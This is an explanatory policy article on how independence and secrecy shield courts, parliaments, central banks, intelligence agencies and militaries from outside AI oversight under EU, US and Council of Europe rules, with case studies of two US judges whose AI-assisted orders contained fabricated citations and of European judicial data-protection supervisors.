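# Oversight of AI in courts, parliaments, central banks, intelligence agencies and militaries

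## How independence and secrecy keep outside regulators away from AI

Courts, parliaments, central banks, intelligence agencies and armed forces are among the hardest public bodies for outsiders to supervise. They are shielded institutions, which means that law, constitutional independence or secrecy protects them from some or all outside supervision. This protection is much older than artificial intelligence (AI). These institutions now use AI systems, but the regulators who check such systems in a hospital or a bank often have little or no authority there.

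### The reasons for the protection

Judges need to be able to rule against a government, or anyone else with power, without losing their posts or pay. The state is a party to many cases. If a government regulator could inspect how a judge reached one ruling and penalise what it found, it would gain influence over later rulings. Legal systems therefore leave the correction of judicial errors mainly to higher courts, on appeal.

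Parliaments supervise governments, so a government agency with power over a parliament's internal work would be supervising the body that supervises it. Most parliaments control their own procedure, and many constitutions protect members from prosecution and lawsuits over what they say in debate.

The case for independent central banks is economic. A government close to an election benefits immediately from low interest rates, while the inflation they may cause comes later. Legislators in many countries have therefore barred ministers from instructing the central bank on rates. Central banks also guard information that traders would pay for, such as the likely direction of the next rate decision.

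Intelligence agencies and armed forces take orders from the government, and their protection from outside regulators comes mostly from secrecy. An agency that reveals whom it is watching may lose the source, and an army that publishes a weapon's weaknesses helps its enemies. In the European Union there is also a legal reason, because the treaties leave national security to the member states. *Recital 24* in the preamble to the EU's AI law (artificialintelligenceact.eu) bases the law's exclusion of military AI partly on the treaties and partly on the role of public international law in defence.

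Some of these reasons justify more protection than others. A judge's independence is a good reason to deny outsiders any power over a ruling, but a much weaker reason to hide the drafting software from an expert who has no such power. Secrecy justifies limiting who may examine an intelligence agency's system, but does not by itself justify exempting the agency from correction.

### What ordinary oversight consists of

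Where nothing blocks it, oversight of AI has five parts: a duty on those who supply or use the system, an overseer with access to it, the skill to judge it, the power to correct what is wrong, and publicity. Two sets of rules illustrate these parts. The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), or AI Act, sets common rules for AI across the EU. The nearest counterpart for the US government's own AI is a memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management rules for federal agencies. The current version, the Executive Office of the President's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), is usually known by its number, M-25-21.

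The memorandum's main duties concern "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. An agency must test such a system before using it and write an impact assessment. A colleague who did not help develop the system must review the assessment. The agency must then monitor the system, train the operators and, where appropriate, offer the people affected a human review and a chance to appeal.

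The AI Act is more demanding about access. The market surveillance authority, a term from product safety law, enforces the Act against those who supply or use AI systems. The European Commission's *Article 74*, the official text of the main enforcement provision, requires suppliers of high-risk systems to give this authority full access to their documentation and their training, validation and testing data. The authority can also obtain source code, but only if it needs the code to assess compliance and has exhausted other tests or found them insufficient.

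Expertise is probably the hardest part of oversight to create by law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the European Union's AI Act, lets the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body, appoint independent experts and auditors for the systems it supervises. The AI Office can order a company to end a violation, fine the company, and publish the decision. In the United States, agencies mostly have to correct themselves. An agency must stop using a high-impact system that fails the minimum practices, but its chief AI officer may waive a practice. The officer must tell OMB within 30 days, and the agency must ordinarily publish a summary.

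Publishing information about AI use lets outsiders notice what the overseer missed. Most US agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses every year. *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, used these inventories to count 1,110 uses at 11 agencies in 2024, nearly double the 571 of the year before.

### Three kinds of shield

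A scope exemption takes an institution or a use outside a law altogether. Under Article 2(3) of the AI Act, for example, an army that uses an AI system exclusively for defence has no obligations under the Act.

A supervisor exemption leaves the duties in force but bars the usual regulator from enforcing them. The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, has such an exemption. The EU AI Act's high-risk rules cover software that helps its judges decide cases, but the regulator that supervises other EU institutions has no power to supervise that work.

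An access limit is a barrier, usually secrecy, that keeps an overseer with formal powers from seeing the information it needs to make a judgment. The US inventories of AI uses are a mild example. According to GAO, the 2020 executive order that created them covered only unclassified and nonsensitive uses. M-25-21 exempts the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies from compiling an inventory at all. OMB still sets rules for part of the Defense Department's AI, but it does not routinely receive an inventory showing where those rules apply.

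Each shield needs a different remedy. A scope exemption leaves a gap that only another rule can fill, either a separate statute or the institution's own policy. With a supervisor exemption, the rule already exists but lacks an acceptable enforcer. That enforcer is often a peer body, an overseer made up mainly of members of the same profession or branch. With an access limit, new duties achieve little unless someone who can see the secret material checks compliance. This could be a cleared reviewer, an overseer outside the agency whose members and staff may see classified material.

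An institution can also escape close supervision without relying on independence or secrecy, if legislators never listed its main work as high-risk. This is largely the case for parliaments and central banks under the AI Act.

### Military and national security uses under the AI Act

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption applies whatever type of entity does the work, so it covers a private contractor running a system for an intelligence service as well as the service itself. Because the purpose must be exclusive, a face-recognition system used by both a counter-espionage service and an ordinary police force has to comply with the Act.

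Plixavra Vogiatzoglou argues in *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) that the exemption is wider than the Court of Justice's case law permits. In its 2020 ruling *La Quadrature du Net*, the court confined the national security exception to purely governmental practices, so EU law applies once a state imposes obligations on private companies in a field that EU law touches. The legislators nonetheless wrote Article 2(3) to cover private entities, and a future ruling could narrow it. Until then, the European Commission and national authorities have to decide how strictly to read the word "exclusively" in the article.

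The court separates national security from ordinary public security by how serious and specific the threat is. A grave threat that is present or foreseeable concerns national security, but the general and permanent risk of disturbances or serious crime does not. A supplier can hardly apply this test when it puts a product on the market, because it does not yet know what threats the buyer will face. Civil society groups fear that governments will stretch the exemption to cover border control.

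The Verfassungsblog article also gives reasons to expect less damage. Security agencies often depend on commercial developers, and a developer that also wants to sell to police forces needs a version that complies with the Act. EU data protection law still applies where the personal data came from private companies or the police. The commercial argument seems sound for products with a wide market, but it is much weaker for a system that a contractor builds for a single classified customer.

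### Courts and EU institutions under the AI Act

Courts, by contrast, are covered by the Act. Its list of high-risk uses, Annex III, has a category called "administration of justice and democratic processes", which includes AI that helps a judicial authority to research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to a concrete set of facts. *Recital 61*, Mishcon de Reya's copy of the relevant part of the preamble, lists the legislators' concerns as bias, errors and opacity.

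The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives examples of which court software is high-risk. Software that drafts judgments is high-risk, even in small claims, and so is software that analyses the facts of a case to pick out precedents. Tools that transcribe hearings, assign cases by workload or anonymise judgments are not. The Commission accepts that a faulty transcript may affect someone's fundamental rights, but does not consider that enough to make transcription tools high-risk. Much of the AI in a courthouse therefore avoids the strictest rules because of how the Commission classifies it, before any question of judicial independence arises.

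The "democratic processes" half of the heading is about voters. The Commission's examples include the targeting of political advertising and apps that match voters with parties, but none is a system that a parliament uses for its own drafting or research. Annex III also has no heading for monetary policy. It does list recruitment for every employer, including a parliament or central bank that screens job applicants with AI.

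For high-risk AI in the justice system, Article 74(8) requires member states to choose as market surveillance authority either their data protection authority or a body that meets the same conditions. That authority's work must "in no way affect the independence of judicial authorities" or otherwise interfere with courts acting in their judicial capacity. A court acts in its judicial capacity when it decides cases, not when it manages its buildings, staff and payroll. EU data protection law has a similar rule for courts.

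Article 74 does not define interference. The most natural reading is that an authority may examine the company that supplies a judgment-drafting tool, because its access rights apply to suppliers, but may not question a judge about using the tool in a case. If so, the protection limits oversight fairly little when courts buy commercial software, but more when a court builds its own, because the court is then both the supplier and the protected user.

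Article 74(9) makes the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) the authority for EU institutions, including the European Parliament and the European Central Bank. The EDPS monitors their compliance, takes complaints from anyone, and can fine them under certain conditions. The only exception to its oversight is the Court of Justice acting in its judicial capacity, for which Article 74 provides no other authority. National courts do have an authority, though it must not interfere with their judicial work.

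Under the European Union's 2026 amendment, public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, request documents about AI systems from the market surveillance authority. Where no such authority exists, they cannot get documents this way, although they keep whatever powers they have under other laws. The amendment also gives the AI Office exclusive competence over many systems when the same supplier built the underlying general-purpose model, but not over AI for the administration of justice. National authorities, which may have far fewer specialists, therefore remain responsible for a large developer's judgment-drafting product.

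### When the high-risk duties begin

None of the high-risk duties apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, which include courts, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The legislators blamed late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. Most of the standards are still missing. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published one, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that has been updated since publication.

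The Act will apply to a high-risk system already in service on the starting date only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A court that introduces a drafting tool in November 2027 could therefore use it for more than two and a half years before the high-risk duties apply.

### The American rules for federal agencies

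OMB issued its M-24-10 rules in March 2024 and replaced them with M-25-21 in April 2025. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, finds that the two have similar elements but that M-25-21 is more flexible and leaves more to each agency.

OMB memorandum M-25-21 applies to all executive branch departments and agencies, including independent regulatory agencies. Federal law classifies the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors as one of these. The memorandum does not cover federal courts or Congress, which belong to other branches. Even for the agencies it covers, it creates no outside regulator comparable to a market surveillance authority. The person who reviews an impact assessment and the officer who grants waivers both work for the agency, and OMB answers to the president.

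M-25-21 does not cover AI that forms part of a national security system. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Defends America's Warfighters and Intelligence Officers* (2026) describes these systems as those that process classified information or support military and intelligence missions. Routine payroll and personnel systems generally fall outside the legal definition, so the memorandum still covers some of the Defense Department's AI. Intelligence agencies have a wider exemption, because the memorandum's duties for high-impact AI do not apply to any of their systems.

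GAO chose 12 agencies for its 2025 study and gathered officials' views at all of them, but it analysed AI inventories at only 11 because the Defense Department was exempt from supplying one.

A White House framework from October 2024, reproduced in AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, covered national security systems. Every federal use of AI was meant to fall under either that framework or the OMB memorandum. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 then ordered a new policy for these systems within 90 days, according to FEDagent's *President Trump Orders National Security Agencies to Accelerate AI Adoption*.

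### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, as long as those activities respect international law and democratic institutions. The treaty does not cover national defence. It requires each party to have an independent oversight mechanism, but a state that relies on the national security exemption can exclude its intelligence services from that oversight. Jurić (2024), in *Legal regulation on the use of artificial intelligence for national security purposes*, finds that the exceptions in the treaty and in the EU's AI Act are both broad and both extend to private entities working in national security.

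During the treaty negotiations, civil society groups opposed a blanket exemption for national security. ECNL, a legal organisation that represented the Council of Europe's conference of international non-governmental organisations, published the conference's statement against it. The negotiators attached conditions to the exemption, so it is not quite blanket. But Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, concludes from the negotiating documents that the negotiators lowered the treaty's overall level of protection.

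The Verfassungsblog article calls the exemption particularly hard to justify because the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds the same European states, has no such exclusion. Someone harmed by a secret AI system could in principle rely on that older convention, but would first have to learn that the system existed.

The EU became the first party to the Council of Europe's AI treaty in May 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026). As of June, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* showed no date of entry into force.

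### Which shield protects which institution

The table covers only the AI Act, M-25-21 and the Council of Europe's treaty. Other laws add further protection.

| Institution | Scope exemption | Supervisor exemption | Access limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts | US federal courts: outside M-25-21 | EU: national courts (partial) and the Court of Justice, in their judicial capacity | None |
| Parliaments | US Congress: outside M-25-21. EU: none, but legislative work is not on the high-risk list | None | None |
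| Central banks | None, but monetary policy is not on the AI Act's high-risk list | None | None |
| Intelligence agencies | AI Act, Article 2(3); M-25-21, for national security systems and all high-impact duties; the treaty, if a state so chooses | None | US: no AI inventory for OMB or the public |
| Armed forces | AI Act, Article 2(3); M-25-21, for national security systems; the treaty, for national defence | None | US: no AI inventory for OMB or the public |

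## Two US federal judges and the AI errors in their orders

The duties to test and document AI in M-25-21 apply only to the executive branch, so they did not bind two federal judges whose staff used chatbots to prepare court orders in the summer of 2025. Julien Neals of New Jersey and Henry Wingate of Mississippi sit in district courts, the trial courts of the federal system. Both withdrew their orders that July after lawyers pointed out serious errors.

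### How the errors got into the orders

On 30 June 2025, Neals refused to dismiss a securities lawsuit by investors against the drug company CorMedix. Senator Chuck Grassley, the Republican chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, later set out the order's errors in a letter to the judge. Grassley (2025) wrote that the order attributed two quotations to the defendants that do not appear in the cited sources, and quoted words from earlier decisions that those decisions do not contain. It also reported that courts had refused to dismiss certain cases when they had in fact dismissed them, an error that favoured Neals's own ruling.

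CorMedix's lawyers wrote to the court on 22 July. Their letter did not mention AI, according to Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings*. The next day, Neals removed the order from the docket, the court's public case file. On 19 August he issued a new opinion with the same outcome. Neals (2025) explained in October that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission and without telling anyone. This broke the policies of both the law school and Neals's chambers, the clerks and interns who work for him. The chambers policy was not written down at the time.

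Wingate's order of 20 July temporarily blocked a Mississippi law against diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools. It named plaintiffs and defendants who were not parties to the case, misquoted the state law and referred to four people who appear nowhere in the case, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*. The state attorney general's office, which was defending the law, asked for a correction. On 23 July Wingate substituted a corrected version, which the committee describes as backdated. The state then asked him to restore the original to the public docket, but he refused and called the errors "clerical", according to Insurance Journal's *Federal Judge in Mississippi Admits Staff Used AI to Draft Inaccurate Order* (2025).

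Wingate (2025) explained in October that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant" to pull together public information from the docket. Both judges said that nobody had entered confidential material into the tools, and that an early draft had reached the docket without the usual review. Both letters contain the sentence "It was a draft that should have never been docketed," which suggests that the judges or their advisers coordinated. The explanations rest on the judges' own word.

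Neals put in writing his ban on using generative AI for research and drafting, and expanded his review of opinions. Wingate now has a second clerk review every draft before he sees it, and his staff attach a printout of each cited case. Wingate's approach looks stronger because it catches a false citation whoever or whatever produced it, whereas a ban depends on staff obeying it. A ban is also hard to define. Neals exempted ordinary research tools with built-in AI, and both chambers already used a citation checker that contained AI.

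### Who found the errors and who obtained the explanations

In both cases, the side that had just lost found the errors. It had good reason to read the order closely, and it had good lawyers (a large firm for CorMedix and the attorney general's office for Mississippi). In a floor speech, published as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*, Senator Grassley said he feared that the truth might never have emerged if the losing party had been poor or had no lawyer. This gap is serious because people without lawyers filed 49% of the appeals in the Ninth Circuit in 2025, according to InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters report.

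The litigants got corrections but no explanations. In Law360's *Fed. Judges Unlikely To Face Discipline For Possible AI Use*, Christina Frohock, a law professor at the University of Miami, said nobody could compel the judges to explain. Lawyers must certify that their filings have a basis in fact and law, and judges can penalise them if there is none, but no equivalent rule applies to judges. Grassley wrote to both judges on 6 October to ask about the tools, the checking and the missing orders, and they answered about two weeks later. He also asked them to restore the original orders to the docket, but neither did. Copies survive partly because the lawyers had attached them to their own filings.

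The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025), which provides central services to the courts, set up an AI task force early in 2025, before either error came to light. It sent interim guidance to all federal courts on 31 July, about a week after both judges had withdrawn their orders. The guidance advises judges not to delegate core functions such as deciding cases, to verify everything an AI tool produces, and to consider whether to disclose its use. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, describes the guidance as voluntary. According to Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025), the courts declined to share the text with reporters. The Administrative Office did summarise it for Grassley, but a litigant who suspects that a judge has ignored the guidance has only that summary to check against.

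None of these three could have ordered either judge to work differently. A litigant can ask a judge to correct an order but has no say over the judge's staff. A senator can ask questions and propose laws but cannot give a judge instructions. The Administrative Office supports judges but does not supervise their chambers. This independence rests on Article III of the Constitution, under which federal judges hold office "during good behaviour" and Congress cannot cut their pay. Neals and Wingate probably explained themselves because of the publicity.

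### What an appeal can catch

An appeals court reads the order and the case record, and can overturn a ruling that relies on a nonexistent precedent. But it would not normally have heard an immediate appeal against either July order. A defendant who fails to get a case dismissed usually has to wait for the final judgment to appeal, and a temporary restraining order, the kind Wingate issued, generally expires too soon to be appealed.

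Wingate later issued a preliminary injunction against the same Mississippi law. Parties can appeal preliminary injunctions immediately, and on 22 October 2026 a panel of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Mississippi, Louisiana and Texas, vacated this one and ordered the case reassigned (Robinson, 2026, *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*). Robinson reports that Wingate's orders contained fabricated parties, fabricated quotations and a nonexistent case. The reassignment is a heavier consequence for Wingate than anything the Senate inquiry produced, but it came 15 months after the first faulty order and does not dictate how his chambers handle other cases.

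Appeals are much less likely to catch errors that leave no trace in the text. An appeals court sees the judge's written reasons but not how the judge arrived at them. If an AI tool summarises a thousand pages of testimony and omits the passages that help one side, or fails to find the precedent that would have changed the result, the opinion will still cite real cases and read like any other. Appeals judges also defer to a trial judge's findings of fact unless the findings are clearly wrong, so if those findings came from an AI summary, they defer to the summary too. Nor would an appeal normally reveal that a clerk had pasted sealed documents into a commercial chatbot. And because each panel decides one case at a time, a research tool that tilted results slightly in the same direction for hundreds of judges could go unnoticed.

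### Misconduct complaints, impeachment and the Judicial Conference

An expert quoted in The Washington Times (2025) argued that AI errors are more than "simple mistakes that can be fixed on appeal", because they show a failure in a judge's basic duties. Anyone can make that kind of charge formally by filing a complaint under the Judicial Conduct and Disability Act. The chief judge of the circuit reviews the complaint and may appoint a committee of judges, which can subpoena documents and witnesses. The circuit's judicial council, made up of fellow judges, can then reprimand the judge or temporarily stop assigning them new cases.

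Of all the formal checks, a misconduct complaint comes closest to examining how an order was drafted, since a committee could question clerks and obtain a chatbot's logs. But the chief judge can dismiss a complaint that is about whether a ruling was right, so a complainant would have to show misconduct, such as signing orders without reading them. Bruce Green, a legal ethics scholar at Fordham, told Law360 that issuing an opinion with nonexistent decisions is not "competent and diligent" work, which the judges' code of conduct requires. He still thought a penalty for one such mistake "highly unlikely". The process is also fairly private. In an order in *In re Complaint of Judicial Misconduct*, Murguia withheld the names of both the judge and the complainant, as the rules required.

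Wingate's history suggests that a circuit will intervene in a judge's work when the problem is easy to measure. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit took a case from him because he was ruling too slowly, and the following year its chief judge barred new civil cases from his court because of his backlog, Law360 reported. Courts can count overdue motions, but nobody keeps a comparable count of orders that a judge's staff drafted with AI.

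Impeachment is the only way to remove a federal judge against the judge's will. It requires a majority in the House and two thirds of the Senate, and the constitutional ground is "high crimes and misdemeanors". A careless citation does not meet that standard. Impeachment might be relevant if a judge sold rulings or deliberately used AI to rig them. The Judicial Conference, a body of senior judges under the chief justice, sets policy for the federal courts and could adopt common standards on AI. It does not hear appeals or direct individual chambers.

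### How many judges use AI

The best figures on federal judges' use of AI come from a survey by Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026). In December 2025 they emailed a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 active federal bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals court judges, and 112 replied. Just over 60% of respondents had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22% did so weekly or daily. Westlaw's AI research functions were the most common tool, at 38%, ahead of ChatGPT at 29%.

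Most of this use is for research. Of the 110 judges who answered a question on purposes, 30% said they used AI for legal research. Two said they used it to draft documents filed in cases, two to make decisions and five to inform decisions. Staff seem to use AI somewhat more, with 40% of judges reporting that others in their chambers used it for legal research. One judge described a clerk's experiment in which an AI tool cited 11 cases, 10 of them fake.

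These numbers are rough. With 112 answers, the margin of error is about nine percentage points even if the judges who replied are typical. Those judges may not be typical, because the survey went out less than two months after the Neals and Wingate letters became public, when admitting to AI use was awkward. Fifteen judges who said they did not use AI in their work had reported using specific tools in an earlier answer. Judges also cannot report AI use they do not know about. Before July 2025, Neals would presumably have answered in good faith that his chambers did not allow AI.

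About a third of the judges surveyed permitted AI in chambers, 20% formally prohibited it, 18% discouraged it and 24% had no official policy. More than 60% had not been offered AI training by their court's administration or were unsure whether they had. Some judges consider bans like Neals's an overreaction. Allison Goddard, a magistrate judge in California, told Bloomberg Government that she uses AI for tasks including first drafts of orders. Xavier Rodriguez, a Texas district judge and a co-author of the survey, had an AI tool redraft findings from a finished case and estimated that it could have cut the wait for a ruling from ten months to two. His estimate rests on a single case, but it shows why courts with heavy backlogs are unlikely to give up the tools.

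### Judiciary-wide policy in late 2026

Federal courts still have only the interim guidance, which remained unpublished in September 2026. Judge Sidney Thomas, who chairs the 24-member task force, said after a meeting of the Judicial Conference that the group had by then identified more than 60 issues and made 30 recommendations. He expected more within a year, which the Conference would then consider. InternetUA reports that the Fifth, Sixth and Ninth Circuits already use AI to check tens of thousands of appeal filings against procedural rules. The Sixth Circuit's Jeffrey Sutton said the system flags papers that need correcting and does not reject appeals.

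The federal judiciary has a separate project on AI evidence that parties offer at trial. Proposed Rule 707 of the Federal Rules of Evidence would let courts regulate machine-generated opinions when no expert witness presents them, and the rules committee has also studied deepfakes. Neither would govern a judge's own use of a chatbot. The judiciary is close to shelving its AI rulemaking because of objections about burdens on litigators and the difficulty of defining AI, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*. Congress has not regulated judges' use of chatbots either. A bill, the *Research and Oversight of AI in Courts Act of 2026*, would create a task force on speech-to-text technology in courts, not on the drafting of rulings.

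### Does pressure from Congress threaten independence?

In his floor speech, Grassley warned that Congress would "step in" if the judiciary did not fix the problem. One objection is that how a judge works is part of deciding a case. Asking who drafted a ruling, and from what, can easily lead to asking why the judge ruled that way. Grassley leads the committee that vets candidates for higher courts, and Congress controls the judiciary's budget. Wingate's order had blocked a law on a divisive subject. A chairman who can demand an explanation for any order containing mistakes can pick the orders whose results he dislikes, and judges may begin to write with the committee in mind.

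Grassley's inquiry did not interfere with the rulings. He wrote to two judges, one appointed by Ronald Reagan and the other by Joe Biden, after both had withdrawn their orders, and asked about tools, checking and records. Neals had already reissued his decision with the same result. Both judges refused the request to restore the original orders and faced no consequences for refusing. Courts demand the same explanations from lawyers.

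On these facts, the reply is stronger than the objection. The objection would be much stronger against subpoenas for drafts or a statute prescribing how judges write opinions. It would also be more persuasive if the judges had explained themselves without the senator's letter, but Neals had declined to comment, and Wingate had written that "no further explanation is warranted."

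## Judges who supervise judges in Europe, England and Brazil

When Neals and Wingate withdrew their orders, no US body was specifically responsible for examining how judges handle software or case data. Many European countries have such a body, at least for personal data, and it usually consists of other judges. It exists because EU law bars the ordinary data protection regulator from doing this job.

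### The European rule

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, applies to courts. Each member state has a data protection authority to enforce it, but under Article 55(3) these authorities "shall not be competent to supervise" how courts process personal data when acting in their judicial capacity. Processing includes collecting, storing, consulting and disclosing data, so a court that feeds witness statements into a summarising tool is processing personal data. Article 55(3) therefore affects who may check much of what courts do with AI.

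This is an exemption from supervision by the regulator. Recital 20, in the GDPR's preamble, gives judicial independence as the reason and states that it "should be possible" for bodies within the judicial system to ensure compliance, teach judges about their obligations and handle complaints instead. A recital creates no duty by itself, and this one is worded as an option, so a country can exclude the regulator without appointing a replacement.

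The AI Act does not exclude outside authorities in this way. If a country makes its data protection authority the market surveillance authority for courts, that authority could inspect a supplier's judgment-drafting tool under the AI Act, but could not use the GDPR to ask what a judge had typed into it.

### How widely the Court of Justice reads "judicial capacity"

The leading case is *X and Z v Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens* (C-245/20), which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in 2022. In October 2018 a journalist approached X and Z at a hearing of the Dutch Council of State, a high administrative court. Z was a party to the case and X represented Z. X noticed that the journalist had papers from the case file showing X's name and address and Z's national identification number. The Council's communication department routinely lent such papers to reporters on the day of a hearing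 and destroyed them that evening.

X and Z complained to the Dutch data protection authority, which replied that it had no power to act. The Court of Justice agreed. It held that judicial independence covers more than making particular decisions, and that the authority could not supervise any data processing in the course of judicial activity where outside supervision could influence judges, even indirectly. That included lending papers to a reporter to help journalists report on a hearing, although doing so decides nothing in the case.

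On this reading, the data protection authority probably cannot supervise most AI that handles case files either. That would include transcription and anonymisation tools, which the European Commission does not count as high-risk under the AI Act, so they could also be exempt from the Act's strictest duties.

Z also argued that Article 55(3) was invalid because it removes one supervisor without obliging countries to provide another. The court answered that the legislators had intended to shield courts only from supervision by an external authority, not from all supervision. That answer is incomplete, because it does not help anyone in a country that has no substitute. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires an independent authority to check compliance with data protection rules. Custers, Louis and colleagues (2022), in *Quis custodiet ipsos custodes*, consider limited or absent supervision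 of courts an interference with that Charter right.

The Netherlands did have a substitute, and the complaint led the court to change its practice. The data protection authority forwarded the complaint to a commission that the administrative courts had set up for GDPR matters. The commission passed it to the president of the division that had released the papers, and he decided the outcome. After consulting the commission, he wrote and published a new policy on access to case files.

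### The substitutes that countries chose

*Supervision of courts' compliance with personal data protection rules*, a survey by the Court of Justice of the European Union, covers these arrangements as of July 2018, two months after the GDPR took effect. It includes 27 legal systems in 26 member states, among them the United Kingdom, which was then a member. Of the 27 systems, 24 had excluded the ordinary data protection authority or were about to. Seventeen of those 24 had a substitute or planned one. The other seven had none: Germany, Belgium, Croatia, France, Italy, Latvia, and the courts of Scotland and Northern Ireland, which the survey counts as one system.

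The law in the other three countries had not clearly excluded the ordinary authority. In one of them, Cyprus, the Supreme Court suspended publication of all rulings in May 2018 until legislators settled the matter.

The table shows the main designs as they stood in 2018, when several were still drafts.

| Supervisor | Where |
|---|---|
| The court itself, without detailed rules | Denmark, Estonia |
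| A higher court | Austria (ordinary courts), Czech Republic, some Polish courts |
| One judge | Ireland, Lithuania |
| A panel or committee of judges | England and Wales; parts of the Greek and Dutch systems |
| A judicial council | Bulgaria, Spain, some Polish courts, part of the Portuguese system |
| Officials outside the judiciary | Finland (chancellor of justice and ombudsman), Slovakia (justice ministry) |
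| A data protection officer for each court | Sweden |
| A separate, mixed authority | Luxembourg |

The supervisors' powers varied as much as their membership. Some could issue decisions, others could only make recommendations, and the Swedish officers could only inform and advise. The researchers identified just three systems, the Finnish, Dutch and Czech, in which a supervisor could act on its own initiative as well as on complaints. Relying on complaints seriously limits the oversight of AI, because people involved in a case rarely know which software the court used and the supervisor is therefore unlikely to hear about a faulty tool.

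Luxembourg's draft law provided for a "judicial supervisory authority" with members from the different types of court and one from the national data protection authority. With one seat, the data protection authority can contribute its expertise without controlling the outcome. Members serve six years, renewable once, and have a duty of secrecy. The judicial authority also covers prosecutors. It can restrict a court's processing of data or ban it permanently, and its decisions can be appealed. Luxembourg enacted the law in August 2018.

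Slovakia instead gave the task to its justice ministry. Custers and colleagues warn that supervision by a ministry may breach the separation of powers. Such supervision also defeats the purpose of Article 55(3), because a minister is a greater threat to judicial independence than an independent data protection authority.

### What changed after 2018

The 2018 count is out of date. Custers and colleagues studied 30 countries, the 27 current EU members plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, using legislation, interviews and a survey that 20 national authorities answered. By July 2020, when their research ended, Ireland had enacted its plan, and a judge assigned by the chief justice now supervises the courts. In Denmark, the president of each court was responsible for its judicial data, and people could appeal to a higher court. The Court of Justice set up an internal committee in October 2019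 to handle complaints about personal data in its judicial work.

Germany's gap was still largely open. Almost all its courts had appointed data protection officers, but these mostly dealt with administration, not cases. Some of the seven systems without a substitute may have created one since 2020.

The study also found that countries read the exemption in two ways. Most use a functional reading, in which the exemption depends on the task, so the ordinary regulator can still inspect a court's personnel records. A few use an institutional reading, which exempts the court as an organisation whatever it is doing. This reading exempts both a court's judgment-drafting software and its payroll software, although judicial independence gives no reason to exempt payroll.

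### The English panel of judges

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR's essentials after leaving the EU. Section 117 of the Data Protection Act 2018, headed *Competence in relation to courts etc*, prevents the Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator, from supervising judges and courts acting in a judicial capacity. The commissioner had that power under the previous law. Parliament did not create another supervisor, so the heads of the courts and tribunals set up the Judicial Data Protection Panel in May 2018.

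The panel consists of three judges. Its terms of reference (Judicial Data Protection Panel, 2023) make it responsible for raising awareness, ensuring that judges have guidance and training, maintaining a complaints system and liaising with the Information Commissioner. The terms do not mention testing software or inspecting courts. The panel's remit includes the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints against Britain's intelligence agencies.

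The best public evidence of the panel's work comes from one of its members, Sir Mark Warby, who reported about three years after it began that it had received around a hundred queries and complaints. About half were outside the panel's remit, including many about the online publication of tribunal judgments, which was the Ministry of Justice's decision. Roughly a third of the complaints were about refused requests for personal data, often a judge's notes or emails. The law exempts that material, so the panel could not uphold these complaints. If these groups do not overlap, about a sixth of the total remained, and some of those came from people who wanted corrections to judgments, which the law also rules out. Warby did not say how many complaints the panel upheld.

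The panel probably got more useful information from data breaches, all of which it asks judges to report. About half involved emails to the wrong person, and around a third involved lost or stolen papers. The panel used the reports to decide what guidance judges needed, and produced a 60-page handbook. A peer body has an advantage here, since judges may report their own mistakes more readily to colleagues than to a regulator that can fine them.

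The Judicial Data Protection Panel has a weaker complaints procedure. Its *Judicial Data Processing Complaints Handling Policy* (2026) excludes complaints about a judge's decision, alleged bias or "a judge not reading documents". The last exclusion has become more important with AI, because someone who suspects that a judge relied on an AI summary and never opened the evidence cannot complain to the panel, although an appeal may be possible. A data privacy officer in the Judicial Office, the civil service body that supports judges, may decide simpler complaints, and a panel member handles complex ones. The panel cannot impose sanctions itself, and it refers serious cases to a senior judge after consulting the judge under complaint.

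The courts have interpreted the exemption broadly. According to the law firm Trowers & Hamlins, the High Court held in a 2023 case, *X v The Transcription Agency*, that the exemption can cover a judge's communications with court staff and third parties and that it continues after judgment. Wiggin, another law firm, reports that the court pointed to the separate scheme for complaints about judges' conduct, which the claimant had already used. But Warby explains that this scheme covers personal behaviour, such as racist remarks or falling asleep in court, not how a judge manages a case.

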